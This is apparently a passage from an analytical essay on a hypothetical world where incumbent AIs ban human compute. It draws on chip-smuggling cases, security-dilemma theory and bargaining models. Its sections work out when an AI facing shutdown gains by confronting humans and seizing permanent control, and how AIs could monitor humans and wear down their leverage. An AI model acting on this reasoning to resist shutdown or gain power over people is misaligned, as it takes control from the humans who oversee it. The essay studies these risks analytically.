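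The range is so wide because the inputs are uncertain. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes into China many times, taking inputs from news reports where they could. On one route, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in other countries. On the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 online listings for controlled chips in China, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Their median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired in 2024, but the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

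Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China across 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses H100-equivalents because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. The central estimate would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. One adds up alleged cases of diverted chips, discounts them for doubtful claims and scales them up for undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each is likely to sell, giving a median of about 700,000.

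That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the sales method borrows heavily from the earlier CNAS model. The other method depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nearly nine-tenths of the documented total also comes from two cases, neither of which had been proven in court when Epoch AI published. Still, both organisations conclude that smuggling was large enough to matter. Epoch AI thinks the true total almost certainly exceeds the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the public allegations.

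### Prosecutions and the push to track chips

The larger of those two cases involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with smuggling AI chips to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Singapore has charged three people in a separate case involving $390 million. Convictions so far involve much smaller quantities, such as the 1,776 H100s covered by one plea deal.

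The other case, Megaspeed, shows why counting chips at the point of sale is not enough. This Singapore-based cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data centres, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Nvidia says it has no proof of smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating.

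Smugglers can also deceive visiting inspectors. Allen cites a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. This is an argument for having chips report their own location, since a copied label would not change the signal a chip sends.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, the same month as the Supermicro charges. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a statement from the bill's supporters citing those charges and an earlier committee report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted chips.

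The bill is looser than its critics and some of its supporters suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that allows several methods, including periodic audits, and objects that smugglers can prepare for audits at predictable times. She says she has no legal training, but the serial-number trick supports her point. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told a congressman that the company could do the tracking.

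By early December 2026, the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia had already announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for government audits.

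Another bill would pay people to monitor one another. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It was then awaiting a House vote.

So monitoring did not expand in a neat order from objects to people. Congress was considering rewards for informants before it required any chip to report its location, and the rule on what rented chips may be used for came before either bill became law. The controls have also hardly affected independent research. The record does support the looser claim that each workaround brought demands for information about more people and more activities.

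### What evasion caused, and what trade politics caused

Evasion explains some of these changes well. The 2023 extension to more countries targeted rerouted purchases. The 2025 rule on subsidiaries was meant to stop blacklisted companies from buying through firms they owned. The rule on renting closed a legal workaround, and the Bureau gave that as its reason for the rule.

Evasion alone is a poor explanation for the loosening of export controls, because the government reopened sales while smuggling was at its height. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips in China if the US government received 15% of the revenue. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that President Trump announced a 25% share for the more powerful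 H200. The rule on subsidiaries lasted about six weeks, and Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) links its suspension to trade negotiations with China. Nvidia, with White House support, also lobbied successfully to remove from the 2025 defence act a bill that would have given American buyers priority.

Some tightening had other causes. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the earlier rules, so the United States was not responding to smuggling when it restricted the chip in April 2025. The restriction did encourage smuggling, however. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July, and Epoch AI says that demand for black-market chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction. The effect of lifting it is hard to isolate, because China then restricted H20 imports itself.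 Still, the apparent drop in demand suggests that looser limits can reduce evasion and so remove one reason for closer monitoring.

Anger at Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also played a part at the end of 2026. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he publicly accepted for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. Eastland presents the new bills as a sign of how far Washington had turned against the company. Some tightening might have come anyway, since the bills had been in progress for months, but it is impossible to say how much of their final support came from smuggling and how much from anger at Huang.

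The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell H200 chips to China but attached new conditions. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, the buyer has to screen its own customers, and the applicant has to list remote users in China and seven other places. The policy gave China a path to better chips while giving the United States a much clearer view of who would use them. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by the end of the year, so the policy may have expanded access less in practice than on paper.

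Access loosened four times in a little over four years, which counts against the idea that evasion only tightens control. Checking was more persistent, but it was also cut back when the government dropped the Diffusion Rule and suspended the rule on subsidiaries.

### How far the comparison carries

Both sides in this case are human states, and the one denied chips is a great power with its own chip industry and police. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and American inspectors cannot search for them there. The United States therefore has to do most of its checking in other countries and through private companies. Incumbent AIs might be able to inspect any building on Earth, so they would have less need to rely on a seller's paperwork.

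American enforcement has also been weak. CNAS put the Bureau's total budget at $191 million and estimated that smugglers' profits from three cases were more than double the Bureau's annual spending on export control enforcement. A better-funded enforcer might have caught the early smugglers and seen less reason to add new checks. It might equally have built a far more thorough system from the start, so the American case is a poor guide to how quickly AI incumbents would move from one kind of check to another.

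The causes of the loosening may be the part of the chip case that applies least to a ban on humans. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, the US government wanted a share of the revenue, and China had enough economic power to make a concession worthwhile in trade talks. Incumbents that already held most of the world's compute would have no chipmaker pressing them to sell to humans. People under a ban would have to offer something else the incumbents wanted, and the incumbents could learn from each new check how little of it those people had.

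## The spiral model: how defensive steps come to look hostile

Control can tighten even between two sides that mainly want to be left alone, if neither can tell what the other's precautions are for. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Most chip smuggling is different, because the smugglers want money and the officials who pursue them understand that.

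Most people can protect their homes without creating this problem, since bars on a window threaten only burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary complained that it could only be meant for attack. Jervis agrees that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but thinks the British often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany's colonies and trade.

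Jervis had already based a theory of escalation on this problem in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In a spiral, each side takes steps to protect itself, the other sees them as hostile, and both become less safe.

The spiral model fits the working case only if both sides want safety more than gain. If the incumbent AIs meant to take everything humans own, people would be right to fear them, and the tightening would be a slow conquest rather than a spiral.

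The measures on each side also have to be ambiguous. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of computing power are hard to tell apart. A laboratory could use the same cluster to train a model that protects hospital networks or one that breaks into them, and an enforcer who only counts operations could not tell which it was doing. It is harder to say whether attack would be easier than defence, because humans and AIs have never fought. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, doubts that such differences matter much. He argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and almost always respond by competing.

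The last premise is that each side fails to see how its own actions look to others. In 1949, a US senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether only countries planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and said that anyone who felt threatened should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. Jervis also quotes a British army memo from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It carefully compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but never mentioned the option of neither building one.

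### Two rounds between the incumbents and a laboratory

Suppose the incumbents limit training only because they fear a hostile rival. A human laboratory notices that the limit applies only to humans and that nobody inspects the AIs. It reasons that anyone planning a takeover would start by removing the means to resist one, so it hides 2,000 chips in a disused warehouse, intending to use them only if the incumbents turn violent.

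In the second round, the incumbents find the chips. They know they mean no harm and assume the laboratory knows this too, so they conclude that it hid the chips for a hostile purpose. They lower the limit, send inspectors to every large data centre and demand detailed plans of the electricity supply. These plans would help the incumbents find hidden clusters, but would also help anyone who wanted to shut down human industry. Laboratories that had obeyed the ban until now move some of their chips before the inspectors arrive. One government quietly works out how to cut power to the incumbents' data centres.

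If the incumbents discover that plan, they will have much better evidence of danger than they had when they imposed the ban. The humans will also have much better evidence than they had then, because they can point to the inspectors. Neither side has changed what it wants, and each can truthfully describe its last step as a response to the other's.

Jervis thinks inspection can calm this kind of fear, because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. He is describing two sides that are each ready to cooperate if the other does. In this case, inspection reassures only the incumbents and gives the humans another reason to worry.

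### When giving way makes things worse

Conciliation can fail because some opponents treat it as weakness. Jervis contrasted the spiral model with ideas about deterrence, and a teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares the two. In the spiral model, one side punishes the other to improve its behaviour but makes it worse. In the deterrence model, one side makes a concession, and the other concludes that threats work and makes more of them. It may also stop believing its opponent's warnings and go too far when one is serious.

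In the working case, a government might threaten to cut off electricity, and the incumbents might respond by raising the limit on training. Under the spiral model, the higher limit would calm people down, whereas under the deterrence model, the government would repeat the threat the next year and ask for more.

Jervis's example of the second danger is British policy towards Hitler. Many people in Britain believed that misplaced fear had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances. The policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security. Understanding the security dilemma therefore made this mistake more likely.

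The two models are hard to tell apart while events are still unfolding. If the incumbents tighten the ban and evasion increases, they could conclude either that the tightening frightened people or that the evaders were hostile all along and the first measures were too mild. The handout lists some conditions that would help to decide between the models. Concessions are riskier when the other side knows its aims are larger than it admits, when it is strong, and when what it gains adds to its power.

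Compute clearly meets the last condition, so the commitment problem gives the incumbents a reason to refuse even a laboratory they believe is harmless. According to the handout, though, standing firm is more dangerous against people who think their demands are legitimate, as many researchers would. Those researchers could see a refusal as unjust even if the incumbents see it as merely cautious.

### What evasion is evidence of

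The incumbents would still have to decide how suspicious to be of a group they caught evading. Suppose that 5% of groups are hostile and that 90% of these evade the ban. Another 30% of harmless groups evade it too, because they are frightened or find the rules inconvenient. Of every 1,000 groups, 45 hostile ones and 285 harmless ones evade, so the chance that an evader is hostile is

45 / (45 + 285) ≈ 0.14.

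Catching a group in evasion should raise suspicion of it from 5% to about 14%. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, and involves no bias.

Now suppose the incumbents impose a harsher ban, and 60% of harmless groups begin to evade. There are still 45 hostile evaders, but 570 harmless ones, so the chance becomes

45 / (45 + 570) ≈ 0.07.

Evasion has become weaker evidence of hostility because so many harmless groups now do it.

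An observer who ignores the effect of its own ban will keep assuming that 14% of evaders are hostile. It will expect about 84 hostile groups among the 615 evaders, when there are only 45. It could make a much larger error by estimating the number of hostile groups from the total amount of evasion. If it still believes that only 30% of harmless groups evade, it will conclude that 525 of the 1,000 groups are hostile, when the real number is 50. The harsher ban would seem to have uncovered hundreds of hidden hostile groups, and the observer would feel justified in tightening it again.

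A rise in reports of smuggling could have misled American officials in a similar way in 2025, after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. The rise was better evidence that buyers had lost a legal supply than that they had become more hostile.

The example assumes that a harsher ban changes only how people behave. If it also makes some harmless groups hostile, the incumbents should put the chance that an evader is hostile above 7%. If the ban turned about one in 21 harmless groups against them, the hostile share would rise from 5% to about 9.5%, and that chance would return to 14%. Frightened groups and newly hostile ones would look the same from outside, because both would evade more. Even incumbents who allowed for the effect of their own ban would therefore find it hard to know how large a correction to make.

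### Whether a spiral needs a mistake

The observer who uses the wrong rate is making an error that better reasoning could fix. Van Evera argues in *Three Types of Spirals* that only some spirals depend on such errors. If all of them did, very capable AIs might avoid spirals.

One of his three types involves no misperception. A state knows that its precautions will threaten and provoke others, but sees no other way to be safe. The incumbents could likewise impose a ban knowing that it would frighten people. Another type depends on the false belief that people give in to threats. When they resist instead, the side making the threats assumes it was too gentle. In the remaining type, one side doesn't realise that it is harming something the other cares about. Van Evera's example is the American advance towards the Yalu River in 1950, during the Korean War. The United States failed to see that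 China had a vital interest in keeping American troops away from its border.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, also thinks spirals can be rational. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), he describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of Jervis's spiral model. Jervis had relied heavily on psychology, such as people's tendency to excuse their own aggression as forced on them but see the same conduct in others as malice. On Glaser's reading, states that want only security can end up competing even without these biases.

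Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) models how defensive steps come to look hostile. Two states each decide whether to build arms, and each has a chance to attack. Each is either greedy or only wants security, and knows only its own type. Each also has some unreliable private information about the other, so a state that wants security may be trusting or fearful, and neither state knows how fearful the other is.

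This second layer of uncertainty makes the spiral possible. Suppose greedy states and fearful security seekers build arms, while trusting security seekers hold back. Building is then evidence of greed, because some peaceful states do not build. A state that sees its neighbour building is right to become more afraid, even if the neighbour is building only out of fear. Suspicion can also fall, because a state that holds back shows that it is peaceful.

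In the working case, trusting laboratories would hand over their spare chips, while frightened and hostile ones would hide theirs. The rise from 5% to 14% reflects this pattern. The incumbents can't avoid it by thinking more clearly, because only the laboratory knows whether it is frightened or hostile.

Kydd also finds that weak states, and those for which an arms race or war would be very costly, are especially likely to hold back to show that they are peaceful. Both descriptions might apply to humans under a ban, so his model gives some reason to expect restraint from them. (How either side could send a convincing signal of good intent comes up later, with other ways to stop the tightening.)

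A small number of truly aggressive parties can be enough to make peaceful ones attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call this the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that people must suspect everyone because they cannot tell the wicked from the righteous. Suppose that being attacked while you wait costs you 10, that attacking first avoids this loss, and that 5% of opponents are certain to attack. You should then attack if doing so would cost you less than 0.5. Other people reason in the same way, so the chance of an attack rises above 5%, and this draws in people for whom attacking costs a little more. If these costs range evenly from 0 to 8, the process continues until everyone attacks. If they range evenly from 0 to 20, it stops with fewer than 10% of people attacking. (The numbers are only an illustration, but Baliga and Sjöström's argument has the same structure.)

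The trap only works if attacking first brings an advantage. Kydd also has to assume such an advantage to get a war between two states that both want only security. A first-strike advantage is easy to imagine in the working case, because humans could do more damage to data centres by surprise, and the incumbents would rather disable a saboteur's equipment before anyone used it. But a spiral of evasion and inspection can escalate a long way even if neither side would gain from a surprise attack.

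Rational parties can therefore spiral if they cannot observe each other's motives and frightened people behave like hostile ones. They would spiral only by mistake if they already had good evidence of peaceful intent, or if they could have made themselves safe without alarming anyone. The incumbents' superior reasoning would help most in these two cases.

Glaser has also argued that Jervis's two models overlook some opponents, above all those that are both greedy and insecure. A human government might want a share of the incumbents' resources and also fear the incumbents. A threat would restrain its greed but increase its fear, and a concession would do the reverse. He adds that pressure can change who holds power in a country without changing anyone's beliefs. A harsh ban could help politicians who had always wanted to break it win office. The incumbents would then face a more hostile government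 even if its citizens' opinion of them stayed the same.

### When confrontation would pay

*Causes of War* and Kydd's article concern states. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a single AI that humans might shut down. The AI can cooperate and accept that risk, or confront humans and seize permanent control. It earns one unit of reward for each period it keeps running.

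The AI values the future slightly less than the present. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward in the next period is worth 99% of the same reward now. A reward of one unit every period forever is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down in each period, cooperation is worth only

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25.

An AI that confronts humans gives up the current period's reward and takes a one-off loss, but then runs forever without any risk. Before subtracting that loss, confrontation is worth 99 periods of reward, compared with 50.25 for not confronting. The AI therefore does better by confronting if the loss is less than 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 periods of reward.

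This is a lot to be willing to give up to remove a 1% risk. However, Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, even an attempt with no other downside would need about a 51% chance of success to be worth making at a 1% risk of shutdown.

| Risk of shutdown per period | Confrontation pays if it costs less than | Chance of success needed for a free attempt |
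|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 8 periods of reward | 92% |
| 1% | 48.75 | 51% |
| 10% | 90 | 9% |

The last column is an addition to Saklakov's model, and it considerably weakens the case for confrontation at low risks. Saklakov also claims that an AI whose goals include no concern for humans would almost always have an incentive to seize control. This fits poorly with the formula, in which the incentive depends on the cost. In one of the paper's examples, a cost of 50 makes confrontation a losing choice at a 1% risk.

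The second half of the paper treats the humans as players too. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, humans who know this have reason to shut it down first, and Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can last, but the paper describes this as a kind of security dilemma, in which each side may still attack because it expects the other to. Saklakov mentions that an AI expecting an attack would have a stronger incentive to confront, but keeps that incentive fixed in the model, whereas a full spiral model would let it change.

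Applying this to rival AIs built by humans goes beyond Saklakov's case, in which the AI is trying to avoid being switched off and has no competitors. The 1% could stand for the chance in each period that a human project produces an AI that destroys the incumbents. But a rival might take only part of what the incumbents hold, which would give them less reason to fight to prevent it. Defeating humanity would also not protect an incumbent from the other incumbents.

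Saklakov's AI also has no option between cooperation and takeover, such as a ban. If closer monitoring reduced the risk from 1% to 0.1% per period, peace would be worth about 91 periods of reward instead of 50, and the largest loss the AI would accept from confrontation would fall from 48.75 to about 8. Successful monitoring could therefore make violence less attractive to the incumbents. But monitoring would have the opposite effect if it raised the risk by provoking people into building weapons or hiding laboratories.

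### Would a much stronger side have anything to fear?

The main objection to applying the spiral model is that it requires both sides to be afraid, and incumbents vastly stronger than humans might not be. Goldstein's ant-hill comparison makes the same point. Jervis's own theory also supports the objection, because it holds that states that could survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement can wait for clear evidence before they react. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could ignore small disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

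Saklakov's model likewise has a level of risk too small to be worth fighting over. With a discount factor of 0.99, once the risk falls below about one in 10,000 per period, confrontation is not worthwhile even if it involves no losses. For a more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.999, the level is about one in a million. Very patient incumbents would thus have to be extremely safe before they lost all reason to act, particularly since greater strength would also reduce their losses from acting.

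Incumbents might be strong but unsure how safe they are. Goldstein points out that a conflict between humans and AIs might be largely digital, that AI systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and that they might make decisions far faster than people can. All of this would make the outcome hard to forecast. But AIs much stronger than humans could probably resolve many of these doubts by watching people closely.

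The remaining doubts would probably be about the future. A hidden laboratory might be harmless today but later discover a method that let it catch up quickly. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's work on why declining powers attack rising ones, which suggests that the motive is much weaker when the rising power has little room to grow. The reply from uncertainty therefore works only if human projects have a real chance of closing the gap before the incumbents notice. If the incumbents could recover from every surprise, they could safely wait, as Britain did.

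The incumbents may also fear one another. As head of the British navy, Winston Churchill worried about warships that small states were buying, because a great power might acquire them by purchase, alliance or force. "It is sport to them," he wrote. "It is death to us." Similarly, a human laboratory that could never threaten the incumbents as a group might still matter if one of them secretly took it over or helped it. Saklakov also suggests that one of two competing AIs might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other.

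This reply holds only if the incumbents are closely matched and unsure that their peace will last. The working case assumes a stable balance, so small human contributions would have to be enough to upset it. Jervis notes that states worry less about each other's arms when they trust a system of collective security, and incumbents that could reliably verify each other's promises might have such a system. Rivalry could also help humans, because an incumbent looking for allies might offer them more compute.

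Human fear alone could start the spiral. Jervis says that a state does not end the security dilemma by becoming so much more powerful than others that it is invulnerable. It can then exploit them safely, so they become more afraid and acquire more arms. People who knew they could not win a war might still hide chips or prepare sabotage, hoping to keep something to bargain with.

For this to lead to harsher control, the incumbents would have to respond to acts that did not frighten them. They might do so because sabotage was a nuisance, or because inspection took almost no effort. Humans would then become steadily less safe while the incumbents stayed as secure as before, so this would not be a spiral in Jervis's sense. Humans would also find it harder to stop by reassuring the incumbents, who would have no fears to calm.

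## How giving way now weakens humans in later bargaining

Incumbent AIs with nothing to fear from humans could still keep asking for more. Giving up compute or research would weaken people in the next negotiation, because both are sources of strength. A country that surrenders a large cluster loses the work the cluster was doing, and also a means of developing defences or making things the incumbents might pay for. It would then be worse off if the next negotiation failed. Paying the incumbents money would make people poorer, but they could bargain next year much as they did this year.

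People could give up many of the hospital computers that read X-rays with almost no loss of bargaining strength. But incumbents worried about rivals would mainly want the large general-purpose clusters and the people who know how to use them. Land is similar, since it is valuable in itself and also supports armies. Political scientists have worked out what this means for states that bargain over it.

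### Bargaining over a source of power

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that divide a territory over many rounds. In each round, one state proposes a new border, and the other either accepts it or starts a war that eliminates one of them. The chance of winning depends on how much land each state held in the previous round, so a state that accepts less land in one round is weaker in the next, and the state making demands cannot commit to stop making them.

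Fearon finds that the weaker state never fights, even though it knows that each concession will lead to another, provided that the land can be divided into pieces of any size and that small losses of land cause only small losses of strength. Each time, the stronger state takes as much as it can without making war worthwhile for the weaker state.

Suppose the whole territory yields 1 unit of income per round, and income next round is worth 90% as much as income now. Owning everything forever is then worth 10 units. Each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and a war would cost the weaker state 1 unit. Delaying the war by one round reduces that cost to 0.9 in today's terms, a saving of 0.1. Giving up 1% of the territory forever also costs 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The weaker state will therefore give up 1% to delay the war by a round. It faces the same choice next round and gives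 up another 1%. If it began with half the land, it would disappear in about fifty rounds without fighting a war.

If the two states were dividing something that did not affect their strength, the stronger one could take 10% immediately but nothing after that. When what they divide does affect their strength, the weaker state loses it more slowly, because it has more reason to resist each loss, but the losses continue long after they pass 10%.

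The demands need not continue until the smaller state has nothing left. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is 25% plus half its share of the land, so that even a small state can defend itself fairly well. A state reduced to 30% of the land still has a 40% chance of winning. War is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to it, the same as keeping 30% forever. It would fight rather than accept less, so the demands stop there. But where a little extra land greatly improves a state's chances, Fearon finds that the larger state usually absorbs all or nearly all of the smaller one.

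As humans under a ban gave up compute, some of their strengths would probably fall faster than others. Cutting power cables or refusing to repair a data centre takes few chips, so humans might keep a substantial amount of this leverage even with very little compute. Their ability to build a competing AI would probably fall much faster, since some of the most important improvements in training help mainly at large scale. Humans might then still be able to cause trouble but never be able to catch up.

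In Fearon's calculations, one state makes every proposal. This matters a great deal when strength simply equals the share of land, because the proposing state can then absorb the other. When strength is more or less sensitive to land than that, the main results hold under almost any bargaining procedure. Fearon also shows that the proposing state never disappears completely, because refusing a tiny demand is not worth a war. People who quietly kept a few machines running would be making such a demand, though incumbents afraid of a rival might not tolerate it.

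### Ten small demands

People could lose a great deal in this way without making an obvious mistake at any point. Suppose the incumbents make ten successive demands. Each time, humans lose 3% of their initial holdings if they yield and 5% if they refuse, perhaps through sanctions or damage to their power grid. If refusing one demand doesn't affect later ones, humans do better to yield each time, and after ten demands they have lost 30%.

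If a single refusal also settled all the later rounds, humans would lose 0.05 in total by refusing the first demand, and they would keep 0.25 that they would otherwise have lost.

| What humans do | Total loss if a refusal settles one round | Total loss if it settles all later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yield ten times | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Refuse the first demand only | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Refuse the fifth demand only | 0.32 | 0.17 |
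| Refuse the ninth demand only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Refuse the tenth demand only | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Refusing the first demand is worthwhile for humans if it has more than about a 7% chance of ending the demands. They lose 0.02 more by refusing it than by yielding, but would avoid losing 0.27 if the other nine demands ended.

Each concession weakens humans, so they lose more if they refuse later. Suppose each concession adds 0.02 to the loss from a later refusal. In the fifth round, a refusal that ended the demands would cause a loss of 0.13 and prevent losses of 0.18. In the seventh, it would cause a loss of 0.17 and prevent losses of only 0.12. People who had waited for a demand serious enough to fight over would by then lose more by fighting than by giving in.

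Fearon, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, calls this piecemeal approach salami tactics. It works because nobody believes a threat to go to war over a small enough demand. In the working case, the incumbents might first halve the limit on training, then ask for a register of chips, then ask to see what the chips were doing. A government that threatened war over the register would sound unreasonable, perhaps even to its own citizens.

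A refusal would settle later rounds of bargaining only if it changed what the incumbents expected. In Fearon's model it can't, because each side already knows everything relevant about the other. But real states sometimes fight wars they are almost certain to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939, and Fearon suggests that some do so to build a reputation. Others may hope that a stronger country will come to their aid. Humans might also build a reputation by refusing early, but the incumbents might see the refusal as hostile and tighten control.

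### When the weaker side fights early

Peaceful surrender depends on each concession being small, and some concessions are large. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river. A state can defend itself while it holds its own bank, but an enemy that has crossed can quickly conquer the rest. A state pressed to give up its bank may therefore prefer to fight immediately, because it could not trust the other side's promise to stop there.

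Humans might lose much of their bargaining power suddenly if they accepted a switch that let the incumbents turn off every human-owned chip. Fitting it to a few machines would change little, but fitting it to all of them could end many kinds of resistance at once.

Under the general rule in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down into conflict if power shifts in a single round by more than the amount that peace saves. In Goldstein's example of an even fight that destroys 20% of the resources, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to humans. If accepting the switch cut their chance of winning from 50% to 20%, the incumbents could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war and would not settle for less. That would leave humans at most 0.36, so they would do better to fight before accepting the switch.

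If the switch cut their chance only to 30%, the incumbents' fallback would be 0.56, and humans could still get up to 0.44 by agreement. The dividing line is a drop of 25 percentage points. (These figures assume that both sides care so much about the future that whatever they receive in the current round hardly counts.)

Humans would get 0.44 only if they captured everything that peace saved. Incumbents who could dictate terms would offer no more than humans' new fallback of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and humans would again prefer to fight first. Powell's appendix shows that a sudden shift of any size can be enough to guarantee a war if the side gaining strength makes the offers, while the shift has to pass the 25-point threshold in this example if the side losing strength makes them.

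Gradual shifts are safer because the stronger side can adjust its demands as it goes, and the weaker side enjoys what it still has in the meantime. But a slow decline can still lead to a fight. If humans cared only about where they would end up, and foresaw a decline that nobody could slow or adjust, ten small drops would give them nearly as much reason to fight at the start as one large drop. Incumbents who wanted to avoid a war would therefore have good reason to take human compute gradually and control the pace themselves, so a long period without fighting would not show that people found the terms fair.

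According to Fearon, this kind of war is most likely when power is moderately out of balance. Between near equals, neither side expects to gain by fighting to change the division. When one side already has almost everything, the rest is not worth a war. He assumes here that both sides are equally good at turning resources into strength. By this reasoning, a long process of denial would be most dangerous somewhere in the middle.

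Better information does not solve the problem either, because it can persuade a side to fight. Before war began in 1939, British leaders became readier to fight as they grew more certain that nothing they were willing to give would satisfy Hitler. Powell thinks most accounts of war as failed bargaining misread this case because they assume that two sides who understood each other would settle. Inspections that made the incumbents' long-term plans clearer could likewise convince people to fight while they still had a chance.

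### How much leverage humans would need

Fearon and Powell mostly compare peace with war. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether a peaceful deal would leave humans better or worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal, which for humans could be much worse than their lives before AI.

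In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans need a certain share to live as well as they did before AI, and this share shrinks if AI helps them to use resources more productively. An AI with no concern for humans has only two reasons to leave them anything. It may depend on their labour and infrastructure, which Mohseni measures by the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. Humans may also be able to damage it if bargaining fails, and he measures this cost as a fraction of the most it could produce. Humans can stay above their earlier position only if

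share humans need < AI's dependence on humans + cost humans can impose.

Suppose humans need a share of 0.20 and the AI's dependence on them is 0.15. If they can impose a cost of 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.25, and a suitable deal exists. If they can impose only 0.04, it is 0.19, and no suitable deal exists. (The example assumes that 0.20 is also enough to keep human workers and infrastructure going, which the model requires for the AI to be fully productive.)

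Humans can lose leverage in this model without conceding anything. If the AI doubles its output while the damage humans can do stays the same, that damage falls from 0.10 to 0.05 of the AI's output. The right-hand side is then exactly 0.20, which is no longer enough.

Closer monitoring would plausibly lower the cost that humans can impose in Mohseni's model, because inspectors who find hidden chips or plans for sabotage reduce the damage people could do. This is an inference, since Mohseni does not model surveillance of humans. If it holds, monitoring that lowered the cost from 0.10 to 0.04 would remove the last deal that kept humans above their earlier position, even if the inspectors confiscated nothing that people used in daily life.

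Even in the better case, where humans could do 0.10 of damage to the AI, it leaves them enough only because of that threat. Humans need 0.20, but their help is worth only 0.15 to the AI, so it would be better off if there were no humans.

The condition also shows only that a suitable deal exists, and humans might not get it. Mohseni traces one illustrative path on which humans need a third of all resources and the AI gradually becomes independent of them. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI can produce about 67% of its full output alone. But humans fall below their earlier position when that figure reaches about 34%, because the AI's growing bargaining power lets it keep most of the gains from cooperation.

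He also proves that the human share never rises as the AI becomes more independent, as humans stand to lose more from conflict, or as the AI gains bargaining power. The share could stay the same for a while, so a small loss of leverage may not reduce it. The proof assumes that humans cannot impose any losses, so it does not cover monitoring directly. An AI that risks less from a breakdown has a better fallback, which suggests that monitoring would work in the same direction, but this too is an inference.

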